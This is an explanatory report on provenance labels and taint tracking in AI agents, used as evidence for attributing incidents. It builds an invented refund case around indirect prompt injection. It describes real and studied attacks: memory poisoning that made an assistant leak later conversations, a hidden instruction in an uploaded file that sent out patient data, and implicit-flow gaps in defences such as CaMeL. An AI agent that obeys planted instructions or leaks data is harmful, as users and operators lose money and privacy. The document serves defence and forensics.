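# Instruction Provenance and Taint Tracking in AI Agents as Evidence for Incident Attribution

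## What does an investigator need to know after an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's outputs become actions such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending an email. The company that deploys the agent (the operator) writes standing instructions for it, a user types a request, and during the task the agent reads web pages, database records, its own saved notes and messages from other agents. Any of this text can change what the agent does next. Instruction provenance is the record of where each piece of text came from. Taint tracking, an older technique from computer security, marks data from chosen sources and carries the mark over to anything a program derives from it. Engineers have mostly wanted both for preventing bad actions, but the same records might also serve as evidence when an investigator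 has to work out where a harmful action started.

### From text to action

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle that a harness runs, using the company's coding agent Codex. The harness builds a prompt and sends it to the model, which either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. The prompt grows at every turn, and an agent could make hundreds of calls for one request and exhaust its context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that a single query can hold. The harness therefore also has to manage what stays in the prompt.

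Once the harness joins all this text together, the investigator has trouble telling where an instruction came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, points out that language models take in trusted and untrusted text as one stream of tokens, with no separation by source. It compares agents with web browsers, which can check where a script came from because the script usually arrives from an explicit address over an encrypted connection, whereas an instruction in an agent's prompt has no such address.

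In an invented example, the refund case, a shop runs a customer-support agent. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, allows refunds up to $200 without approval. A customer asks where a parcel is. The model requests an order lookup, and the harness appends the result, which shows that the parcel is late and the order cost $180. The model then requests help articles about late parcels, and the harness appends one. Someone has planted a sentence in it instructing support agents to refund delayed orders to a specified bank account. The model next requests a $180 refund to that account, and the harness sends the money. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads while doing another task.

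A harmful action can originate in any of eight places, or layers.

| Layer | Who controls it | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer | A trained readiness to follow instructions found in text |
| System prompt | The operator | Permission to refund up to $200 |
| Harness | The operator or a software supplier | Joins the texts and executes the refund |
| User input | The user | "Where is my parcel?" |
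| Tool output | Whoever runs the service behind the tool | The order record: late, $180 |
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can edit it | The help article with the planted sentence |
| Memory | Earlier runs of the agent, and so whatever they read | Nothing |
| Another agent | That agent's own layers | Nothing |

Software can label six of these because they reach the model as text. It cannot label the weights this way, and it may not be able to label a fault in the harness. An investigator therefore cannot use labels to trace an uninstructed action, meaning one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take, to the weights. The case has to rest largely on the absence of any text that would explain what happened.

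Text can also move from one layer to another before it causes harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which malicious instructions from an untrusted document or website entered the app's stored memories. The app then kept sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. An investigator who examined only one of those conversations would trace the leak to memory but miss the document or website that the instructions came from.

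### What an ordinary log leaves out

Most operators keep some record of what their agents do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a typical format for logging calls between agents. Each entry holds the time, identifiers for the task and the call that led to it, the calling and called agents, the skill invoked, the permissions used, the outcome, the duration and any error code. In the refund case, the entry would show roughly that the support agent called the payment service for a refund, using its permission to issue refunds, and that the refund was completed.

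The entry would be the same if the customer had asked for a refund and given the account number, if the operator had written a careless rule into the system prompt, if a bug in the harness had swapped two account numbers, or if the model had decided on the refund unprompted. The format has no field that records whose text led to the call.

Richer logs help a good deal. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term invocation-level logging for records of each model call and tool use as it happens, which may include prompts, responses, arguments and results. A full record of a run is called a trace, and a patient reader would find the planted sentence in a trace of the refund case. But as *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes, a trace records what each step did and not what it relied on, so the reader has to infer the dependencies. Timing is a poor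 guide to them, because the help article and the order record both arrived shortly before the payment. Timing is even less reliable when several processes run at once, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that clock order does not establish causality between concurrent workers. The same work notes that an entry such as "selected tool A" records the outcome of a decision but not the alternatives, constraints and evidence behind it.

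Nian and colleagues state the problem of missing fields as a proposition. If software needs a field to check a rule against the log, and that field is absent from every step that could bear on the rule, the verdict is "undecidable", a third value alongside "complied" and "violated". They admit that this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice. Suppose the shop has a rule that refunds may go only to accounts supplied by the customer or held in the customer's file. If the log has no field for the origin of the account number, software can't check that rule, no matter how many refunds are logged.

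*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a log entry that adds the missing field, a data-flow block, to the usual details of a tool call. The block records taint labels for the inputs and outputs and where the output went next, so an investigator could follow the taint without rerunning the session. The paper presents the entry as an example format and does not test it on an incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and advises developers to log how retrieved information influences decisions, which it lists among the agent's reasoning traces. This is the right goal, but reasoning text is the model's own output and may not report that influence accurately.

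### Labels and flows

A provenance label records the source of a piece of text or a value. Labeling is difficult when something came from several sources. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the standard answer. In her model, every object belongs to a security class, and a rule specifies which classes may flow into which. Anything computed from objects *a* and *b* gets the class *a* ⊕ *b*, the lowest class into which both may flow. In one of her examples, the classes are sets of properties, so a result that draws on medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial} and may go only where both are permitted. Provenance works the same way if the properties are sources. A reply built from the order record and the help article carries the label {tool output, retrieved document}.

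Denning also separated two ways in which information travels. An explicit flow moves content directly, as when a program copies *c* into *b*. An implicit flow runs through a choice. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give a two-line program to show it, where *x* is either 0 or 1:

`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

When the program ends, *y* equals *x*, although no statement copied *x*. This holds even when *x* is 1 and the second assignment never runs. In an agent, the account number copied from the help article into the refund request is an explicit flow. The decision to issue a refund is an implicit flow from whatever influenced the model to make it, and the call may contain none of that source's wording. Labelling is harder when a planted sentence persuades an agent *not* to do something, such as raise a fraud alert, because a log of actions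 has no entry for the omission.

Labels come in two main kinds. A confidentiality label limits who may learn a piece of data, which was the main concern of military computing in the 1970s. An integrity label limits what the data may influence, and this is the kind that bears on the refund case, since the help article was no secret. Kenneth Biba developed the idea in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Under his low-water mark policy, a program that reads an object drops to the lower of its own integrity level and the object's:

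new level of program = min(level of program, level of object)

Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a program that reads an object of lower integrity drops to that object's level, and from then on it may modify only objects at or below that level. A support agent under this policy would lose access to payments as soon as it read a help article that outsiders can edit, so it couldn't issue even legitimate refunds for the rest of the run. Biba conceded that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lock itself out of objects it needed, and the only remedy was to restart it.

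Biba then described a variant that blocks nothing. Every object carries a "corruption level", the lowest integrity level of any information that *could* have gone into it. The label serves only as evidence, and nearly fifty years later it is close to what an incident investigator would ask for. However, it puts a bound on possible contamination without establishing that any took place. Biba noted that a trace of the data a program actually used could narrow that bound.

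Program taint trackers apply such labels to data in running software. The best known example for phones is *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010), which modified Android so that data acquired a label at a source, such as the GPS receiver, and kept it through variables, files and messages between apps. When labelled data reached a sink, usually the network connection, the system logged the labels, the app responsible and the destination. In a test of 30 popular apps, it recorded 105 transmissions of labelled data, of which the researchers judged 37 clearly legitimate. The tracker could establish that a user's location had gone to an advertising server, but people still had to decide whether it should have. Enck and colleagues also acknowledged that an app could evade the tracker through implicit flows.

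In the refund case, the source is the point where the help article enters the prompt, and the sink is the refund call. The language model between them has no variables with readable names and no `if` statement to inspect. Information-flow control, which allows or blocks actions by their labels, therefore needs a rule for deciding which labels the model's output carries. The cautious rule treats every output as derived from everything in the prompt, so every action soon has the same labels, a failure known as label creep.

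### Four questions about one refund

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on the security of one tool-using agent, calls for traces that let an investigator determine what information the agent had, how it reached its decision, what permissions it acted under and which external component influenced the result. These four questions need different evidence and have different answers in the refund case, though they are easily treated as one inquiry into "where the action came from".

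An investigator needs to know which sources were *present* when the model requested the refund. These were the system prompt, the customer's message, the order record and the help article. A stored copy of the exact prompt is enough to establish this, provided the harness kept the prompt as sent and not a version it shortened later.

An investigator needs to know which inputs *influenced* the action, and the answer can differ for each part of it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a tool call involving a reservation, where one chain of evidence traces the choice of tool back to a policy and another shows where the reservation number came from. In the refund case, the account number came from the article and the amount, most likely, from the order record. It is harder to establish why the agent chose to pay. The planted sentence is the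 most obvious explanation, but a model already inclined to compensate customers for late parcels might have taken only the account number from it. An investigator can run a counterfactual test by removing the sentence, running the agent again from the same point and checking whether it still issues a refund.

An investigator needs to know which sources had *authority* to direct the action. The operator had it and had used it to permit refunds up to $200, but had not ordered this one. The customer could presumably have asked for a refund but did not. The help article could inform the agent about parcels but had no authority to direct payments. Tracking alone cannot establish who had authority, because that depends on rules that people set, and the rules are often vague. Agents routinely follow directions from tool descriptions and add-on skills, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes,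 and would be much less useful if they could not, so a rule that documents may never give instructions would not help. A source can also cause an action without justifying it at all. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false memory item.

An investigator needs to know who is *responsible*. The attacker plainly is, but others may be too. The operator let an agent that reads editable articles send money to any account, the supplier of the harness passed the article along unmarked, and the developer trained a model that followed it. How the loss is divided among them depends on contracts, law and the official definitions of an incident, as well as on the facts of the run. Nian and colleagues include responsibility in their audit verdict and, in the simple case, determine it by recovering the chain of delegation from user to agent to tool to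 service. For the refund, that chain would run from the customer through the support agent and the refund tool to the payment service. An investigator could recover every link correctly and still not find the person who planted the sentence, because that person made none of the calls.

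## How can each piece of text be labelled with its source?

In the refund case, the harness first holds the help article containing the planted sentence as a data object, and it can attach any details it has, such as which tool fetched the article and when. When the harness assembles the prompt, it drops most of those details and usually keeps only a short marker giving each message's role, such as "user" or "tool".

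Engineers can put a source label in the model's input or in the harness's own data. A label in the input is meant to change the model's behaviour, for instance by making it less likely to obey a web page. A label in the harness's data is a record that an investigator can read afterwards, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether it affected the model.

### Role markers and the instruction hierarchy

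Chat models receive a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. A chat template, formatting code supplied with the model, turns the list into tokens and puts special markers around each message. Different model families use entirely different tokens for the same role, so *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which compares how models treat the same text under different roles, lists the exact markers for each model it tests. In Qwen models, for example, each message opens with a start marker followed by the role's name and closes with an end marker.

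Some templates lack a marker for one of the roles. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B's template has no system role and merges system text into the user's turn. If the shop ran its support agent on that model, the operator's refund rules and the customer's question about a parcel would reach the model as one user message.

A model must be trained to give a marker any authority. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 training models to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, an ordering they called the instruction hierarchy. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has six levels. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System messages, which only OpenAI can write, rank next, followed by developer messages, user messages, and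 then guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. ("Developer" here means a company that builds on OpenAI's models, so in the refund case it is the operator.) Tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message rank last and have no authority. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, lists root, system, developer and user levels for a December 2025 version.

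The role marker doesn't fully determine a text's rank under these rules, because a higher-ranked instruction can delegate authority to a lower-ranked text. The help article in the refund case has no authority by default. But if the shop's system prompt told the agent to follow the procedures in the shop's help articles, the planted sentence would be in a document that the operator had told the agent to obey.

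The ranking also covers rules that may never appear in the prompt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy in the Model Spec has an authority level, as does each instruction in a conversation. OpenAI trains its models on these policies, so some may influence a model's behavior through its weights, which labels on the prompt can't cover.

### Stronger marks

A role marker appears at the edge of a message, so in a long article thousands of tokens can separate it from a planted sentence. Researchers have tried to make the boundary between trusted and untrusted text clearer. StruQ, short for structured queries, separates the trusted prompt from the untrusted data in the model's input. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text throughout. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and segment embeddings add the token's role to those numbers.

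*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) divides these methods into those that strengthen the signal of a text's role in the text stream and those that strengthen it in the model's internal representations. A log of the prompt would preserve marks in the text, although an investigator would also want the article as it stood before the harness marked it. Segment embeddings would not appear in a text log, so the investigator would have to know how the model's software assigned them.

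### Do models act on the markers?

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions of different rank. The authors work at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security. On average, models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction in 84.6% of cases, and followed the user's task over an instruction planted in a tool's output in 69.6%. Without any conflict, they passed the corresponding checks 96.6% and 98.3% of the time, so the conflicts caused most of the failures.

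Scores varied widely between models. On the planted instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT 5.4 scored 97.2%, while Qwen 3 235B-A22B scored 5.4%. Some models handled one kind of conflict much better than the other. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on conflicts between system prompts and users, but 61.2% on conflicts between users and tools. Models averaged 76.7% on the category closest to the refund case, which McCauley and colleagues call parameter authorization. In this category, the agent may use a tool but not with the arguments or targets that the planted text supplies.

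Warnings in the system prompt helped some models. The average score against planted instructions was 63.4% with no warning about tool outputs and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20's score rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B-A22B's barely changed.

These figures give an investigator limited evidence about the cause of the refund. If the shop's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the planted sentence would be a less likely explanation than if it ran on Qwen 3 235B-A22B, and the investigator would have more reason to examine other explanations. The investigator still shouldn't rule the sentence out, because the benchmark builds its planted instructions from templates, while real attackers can keep rewording theirs. Ye and colleagues also point to earlier work in which human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

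Such a benchmark can't show whether the role marker caused the result, because a system prompt usually also differs from other text in position and wording. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors by keeping each instruction's wording fixed and changing only its delivery. In one trial, the operator's policy, the repository's configuration, the user, a saved memory note and a tool result each specified a different style for the names of data fields. Qwen3-8B used the tool result's style, capitals joined by underscores. The researchers scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

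The order of conflicting lines strongly affected which one the models followed. When both lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and whether its step-by-step reasoning was on. When the lines were in separate messages, that range fell to 23% to 63%. Qwen 3 models followed an operator's line placed first in the system message in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow a ranking, did so in 63% and 76%. Training probably explains the gap, although the two model families also use different chat formats.

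When a task required the model to call a tool or write a file, a labelled operator line prevailed less often at the start of the system message than at the start of a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model tested. Laddha and colleagues can't say that the system role itself causes this, because the chat templates also put the tool definitions in the system or developer turn, so moving the line also changes its position relative to those definitions. The instructions were mostly single lines in English, and hosted commercial models may behave differently. Still, an investigator can't assume that the agent gave a rule extra weight just because the operator wrote it in the system prompt.

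*How Language Models Choose Sides* also found mixed results across eight models and 41 kinds of conflict between instructions. It measured how much more often a model follows the system instruction than it would if both instructions came through the same channel. Three models followed it more often, three less often, and two showed no real effect, including the Gemma model without a system role. Scores ranged from +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B to −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B.

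The model's reply is also unlikely to reveal which instruction it dropped. In the trials with two conflicting instructions, Laddha and colleagues used keyword patterns to identify replies that mentioned the conflict or hedged. These made up at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the instructions.

### Reading the label from inside the model

An investigator might try to examine how the model represented each text, rather than rely on its reply. Ye and colleagues built a role probe for this, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model has assigned to a token. They trained it on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so it could learn only the effect of the markers.

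They then took text from real users in 200 conversations and rewrapped it as tool output. If the models tracked the marker, the probe should have identified the text as tool output. Across four open models, the probe gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" no more than about 20%. The models' internal representation of the source depended far more on how the text sounded than on its marker. In another 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the planted command least like user text and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text.

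The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish roles better. But the finding is a reason not to treat a model's internal role assignment as evidence of where text came from. In the refund case, a probe might well classify the planted sentence as user text. That could help explain why the model obeyed it, but it would also point the investigator to the customer, who did not write the sentence.

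### Labels in the harness

A harness can avoid this confusion by storing the label separately from the text. When it fetches the help article, it can put the text in one field and the source details in others, including the name of the search tool, the article's identifier and version, the time of retrieval and the number of the step that requested it. The article's author controls only the text. A line in the article claiming that the next sentence comes from the customer might influence the model, but it wouldn't change the source fields unless the harness filled them from the article's text.

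Wang and colleagues sort provenance records by how they were created, which is useful for judging how reliable they are. The harness writes an *instrumented* record as it runs. A person or model assigns an *inferred* record later, by judging the trace. The agent supplies a *declared* record, for example by citing a document in its answer. Wang and colleagues rate declared records as the weakest because an agent can cite a passage it didn't use. The harness's label on the help article is instrumented, so it is good evidence that the article entered the prompt, provided nobody has altered the stored record.

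The role of a message also starts out as harness data. In OpenAI's message format, the application sets the role and the model can't, so an investigator who has the stored message list can read the roles directly. The roles are coarse, with only five possible values. A role may also not match the text's actual source, because an operator can send messages in the assistant's role that the model never generated. Operators may not know about system messages that OpenAI has inserted, so the shop's own log could seem complete to the shop and still lack text that the model read.

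### How finely to label

The harness can label units of text of very different sizes. A label on a whole run, listing every source the agent read, is easy to add and shows whether the help article was among them. Labelling each message takes little extra work, since the harness already handles messages one at a time, and it separates the article from the order record. However, a message label can't separate several sources within the same message. In the trials by Laddha and colleagues, the operator's policy and the repository's configuration shared one system message, so the label "system message" would have covered both.

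A span label solves this by recording where each source's text begins and ends within the message. OpenAI's format allows something close to this, because a message can contain several chunks and an application can put untrusted text in separate chunks. The harness has to mark the spans while it assembles the prompt, when the source of each piece of text is still known. It must also recalculate the spans whenever it shortens or summarises the conversation, or they will mark the wrong words.

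Labels can also be attached to single tokens. Wang and colleagues describe token and span records as the finest but most resource-intensive. For recording where text came from, token labels add little to span labels. If an article fills tokens 4,001 to 5,000 of a prompt, one label with the two end positions holds the same information as a thousand identical token labels. Token labels are worth the extra resources only when the value differs from token to token, such as an estimate of how strongly each token affected the output. All of these labels are also limited by the source information available to the harness. The help article arrives from the shop's search tool as one block, so the harness has no basis for labelling the planted sentence differently from the legitimate sentences around it.

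The labels described so far apply to the model's inputs. To examine a harmful action, an investigator also needs labels on the model's outputs, and the natural unit to label is the argument, meaning each value in a tool call. The preprint *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that keeps a set of possible influences for each protected argument and a separate set for the decision to make the call. In one example, a log from an automated software test may supply the path of a file that failed, but may not fill in the field that marks a change as approved.

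Santos-Grueiro's central rule is to track "provenance of influence, not only provenance of bytes". Suppose an agent calls a file-writing tool whose name comes from the operator's trusted list, but text on a web page may have prompted the agent to choose that tool. This influence is an implicit flow, so the system treats the name as derived from the web page. By the same rule, the word "refund" in the shop's tool call would carry the help article's label as well as the operator's. This requires rules for carrying labels through the model's output, which are much harder to get right than the labels on inputs.

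Besides storage, argument labels require someone to classify every field of every tool by how much it can affect the outside world. The system rejects any call with a field that nobody has classified or whose origin is unknown. In a test of 400 coding episodes, 231 ended with the task safely completed, and some of the other 169 may have been ordinary failures by the model. Santos-Grueiro observed no case of outside text gaining authority that it lacked, but this result depends on the provenance records being right, since provenance tracking is one of the design's trusted components. Even when the system blocks nothing, the labels would help an investigator considerably, because they would record separate origins for the amount and the account number of a refund.

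### Channel and authorship

Every label described so far records a channel, the route by which text reached the agent. Investigators usually want to know who wrote the text, and in ordinary use the channel does not always identify the author.

In one *Model Spec* example, a user asks for help with an email summarising an article and pastes the article into the message. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (a US social security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The whole message has the role "user", and the user did send it, but presumably didn't write or even read the request at the end. OpenAI wants the model to ask for confirmation when the origin of an instruction is unclear. Its definition of the user role makes such ambiguity likely, because the role covers both what end users type and, as a catch-all, other data that someone wants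 to give the model. A harness could label the text more precisely by recording that the user pasted it, if the app's text box reports this, but the label still wouldn't show where the user had copied it from.

The operator's messages can also contain other people's writing. An operator might build its system prompt from a template into which the harness inserts the latest help article before each conversation. The article would then arrive under the operator's name and with the operator's rank. Tool definitions routinely create a similar problem. An outside supplier may have written them, but the chat formats of all three model families tested by Laddha and colleagues place them in the system or developer turn. Labelling spans before the harness fills the template would keep the article's source separate from the operator, whereas labelling them afterwards would attribute everything to the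 operator.

Trusted tools routinely return text written by strangers. McCauley and colleagues planted instructions in a code repository's README file, a product description and a customer's support ticket. The agent received each of these through a tool it needed for its task. In the last case, the label "support ticket tool" would be correct, and the tool would have worked as intended. The operator may control that tool and have good reason to trust it, but anyone who can open a ticket can write the text it returns.

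With memory, the same problem can appear later, as in the attack on ChatGPT's stored memories. The role marker can make it worse. In the trials by Laddha and colleagues, a note saved in an earlier session arrived in the user's role. The harness would have to save the note's source with it.

The table labels each item in the refund case, assuming that the harness keeps good records and that the agent found the article through a search tool.

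| Item | Role marker | Harness label | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule allowing refunds up to $200 | System or developer | System prompt, version number | Who at the shop wrote or approved it |
| Description of the refund tool | System or developer | Tool definition, supplier's name | Who at the supplier wrote it |
| "Where is my parcel?" | User | User input, customer's account | Whether the account's owner typed it |
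| Order record: late, $180 | Tool | Tool output, order database | Who entered each value |
| Help article with the planted sentence | Tool | Retrieved document, article identifier and version | Who wrote each sentence |
| Requests to look up the order and search for articles | Assistant | Model output, step number | Which texts prompted them |
| Request to refund $180 to the account | Assistant | Model output, step number | Where the amount, the account and the decision came from |

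The order record and the help article have the same role marker, so an investigator with only the roles couldn't tell which of them contained the instruction. The harness labels distinguish the two, and a search of the stored text would then find the planted sentence in the article. But the label "retrieved document" is equally accurate for the planted sentence and the legitimate ones. A line that a careless employee had pasted in from the shop's internal payment procedure, account number included, would also have that label. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from the agent's records whether an outsider had committed a crime or the operator's own staff had made a mistake.

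The help centre's edit history, if it keeps one, would show which account added the sentence and when. With the article's identifier and version number, the investigator can find the right edit even if someone has since removed the sentence. If the account belonged to an employee whose password had been stolen, the investigator would also need the help centre's login records.

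## How do labels travel through an agent while it runs?

The harness can label the help article when it arrives, but an investigator who wants to explain the refund needs a label on the refund request, which the model wrote. Systems that track labels through agents treat the model as a black box and derive the label of its output from the labels of its input.

### The join rule

Under the cautious rule, a model's output takes the combined label of everything the model read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, state it with Denning's rule for combining labels, now called the join and written ⊔. If the messages in the prompt have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ and the tool descriptions have the label ℓₜ, then

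label of output = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ ℓₜ

The simplest integrity labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. T ⊔ T is T, and any join that includes U is U. One untrusted help article therefore makes the output untrusted, however many trusted messages surround it. Confidentiality works the same way with public (L) and secret (H). A full label is a pair, and the join treats each half separately:

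(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H)

A reply that draws on a public help article and a private order record is therefore both untrusted and secret. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) puts trusted at the top of the integrity order, so its rule gets the same results by taking the higher of two confidentiality labels and the lower of two integrity labels.

Two-valued labels are enough for blocking an action, but an investigator needs to know who might have influenced it. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that are sets of people. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written a piece of data, and the join of two such labels is their union. A confidentiality label can list everyone allowed to read the data, and the join is the intersection. In the refund case, the request to pay would have the integrity label {operator, customer, order database, help-centre editors}. This is more useful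 than "untrusted", but it is still a list of candidates, much like Biba's corruption level. The label would be the same if the model had ignored the article.

Tools pass labels on too. In Costa and colleagues' model, a tool's result and anything the tool writes take the labels of the request and of everything the tool read. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an attack that shows why tools should pass labels on. A user asks an agent to append `medical.txt`, which comes from an outside database, to the internal file `clinical.txt`, and to send the combined file to a doctor. The agent merges the files without reading them. When it later opens the new file, it finds an instruction that someone hid in `medical.txt`, follows it, and sends the patient data to an attacker. The new file's name and location look internal, but under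 the join rule the file is untrusted as soon as the agent creates it.

The simplest way to apply the rule to an agent is to keep one running label for the conversation:

new context label = old context label ⊔ label of new message

Every tool call the model requests then carries the context label, which can only rise. This causes label creep, which designers have mostly tried to avoid by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation altogether.

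### Separating the planner from untrusted text

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent between two models, an arrangement now called the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no access to tools reads the untrusted data. The privileged model never reads that data and refers to it only by variable name, so in the refund case it could send the customer the contents of `article_1` without seeing the planted sentence.

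In 2024, Wu and colleagues built f-secure, an early version with label checks. Its planner writes one structured step at a time, and ordinary rule-based software carries out each step. A security monitor stores the outputs and controls which ones the planner can see. If the user asks for a summary of an untrusted file, the planner can refer to the file's content as the output of step 1 and direct another model to summarise it, but the monitor blocks the content from entering the planner's own prompt. Wu and colleagues prove that, in their formal model, an attacker who controls untrusted data can't change the sequence of steps.

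Later researchers found gaps in f-secure's design. Girrens and Wang point out that it doesn't check the integrity of the arguments on every tool call, so a step the planner chose properly can still act on an attacker's data. Costa and colleagues report that the working system, as opposed to the formal model, allowed implicit flows to affect the plan.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps a running context label for the planner, the model that reads the conversation and chooses the next tool call. To keep that label from rising, FIDES compares it with the label of each field in a tool result. If a field would raise the context label, FIDES stores its content under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. The planner sees all other fields as usual. For example, a list of emails might reach it with the timestamps visible and the subject lines replaced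 by names such as `#read_emails_0.subject`.

The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading its content. Just before the call, FIDES replaces the variable's name with the stored content, which keeps its original label. A tool call has one label for the decision to make it and a separate label for each argument. Suppose a user asks the agent to send three emails to a colleague on Slack. The decision to send and the colleague's name are trusted because they come from the user's request, while the body of the message is untrusted.

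Before each call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy for that tool. Under the stricter integrity policy that Costa and colleagues describe, a consequential action may go ahead only if

label of decision ⊔ labels of all arguments = T

A confidentiality policy lets the agent send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. Operators can relax the integrity policy for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message body. In the version that Costa and colleagues tested, a failed check stops the call and returns a notice to the planner, which can try something else.

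When the agent needs information from a variable, the planner can send a question and a list of variables to a quarantined model, which has no tools. FIDES puts the answer in a new variable and labels it with the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables used, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. The planner can also read a variable directly, which raises the context label for the rest of the run.

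As a compromise, FIDES also lets the planner require the quarantined model to answer with yes or no, or with an item from a fixed list, and the label then records this restriction. A policy might accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. But one bit can still decide a payment. If the shop's planner asked whether the help article entitles the customer to a refund, the planted sentence could change the answer to yes. The attacker could cause a refund this way but couldn't supply the account number. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests, so they give no evidence of how often it goes wrong.

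The formal guarantee for confidentiality covers only explicit flows. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee that also covers implicit flows but judged it too restrictive, because an agent that had read secret data could then call almost no tools with public effects. One of their traces, from a simpler version of FIDES that can't look inside variables, shows an implicit flow that affects integrity. A user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. This version hides the channel names and messages from the planner, but the planner can still count the messages and picks a channel with none. Anyone able to post in those channels could presumably have changed the choice, and the decision would still have had a trusted label.

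### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model turns the trusted request into a program, and a quarantined model interprets untrusted tool outputs but cannot change the program. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a record, called a capability, to each value, listing where the value came from and who may receive it. At each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the capabilities of the arguments. A payment tool's policy could require an account number to come from the customer's file.

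Such policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't. But Girrens and Wang argue that the protection is only as good as the policies written for each tool.

For an investigator, CaMeL's main advantage is timing. If the privileged model wrote a refund call into the program before the agent fetched the help article, the article can't be the reason the call is there. The article may still have determined whether the program reached the call, or supplied the account number. In FIDES, the planner chooses calls as the agent runs, so the investigator has to rely on the context label to rule the article out.

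The interpreter's tracking has gaps of its own. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe two. One is a version of Denning and Denning's problem with assignments that never run. A program along these lines shows it, where `rich` and `tmp` both start as true and public:

`if balance > threshold: tmp = False`
`if tmp: rich = False`
`if rich: send_email(attacker)`

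If the balance is high, the first line makes `tmp` false and marks it secret. The second line assigns nothing, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and the third line sends the email. If the balance is low, `tmp` stays true, `rich` becomes false and no email is sent. The attacker learns whether the balance is high, even though `rich`, which determined whether the email was sent, has a public label. Labels that record sources could presumably fail in the same way by omitting a document that determined whether an action ran.

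The other gap is in the retry loop around the interpreter, which is ordinary code without tracking. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data. An attacker can recover a secret one bit at a time by rerunning a suitable program many times.

### Designs from 2026

Garby and colleagues respond to these gaps with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that also labels the conversation with the model. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of the messages sent, and any code the model writes in reply runs under that label. If a program would add a message to a public conversation only when some secret is true, LLMbda halts the run, because the message's presence or absence would reveal the secret. A program can also fork a conversation, let the model read an untrusted document there and then discard the fork. Programmers can therefore use the dual-model pattern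 where they need it instead of building the whole agent around it.

LLMbda comes with a mathematical guarantee, called noninterference, about every program in the language. Take two runs of a program whose inputs differ only in their untrusted text. Let μ and ν be the probability distributions of the trusted outputs. Each may add up to less than 1, and the missing part, written div, is the probability that the run never finishes. The theorem states that some single distribution, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both μ and ν at every outcome. It follows that

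½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν))

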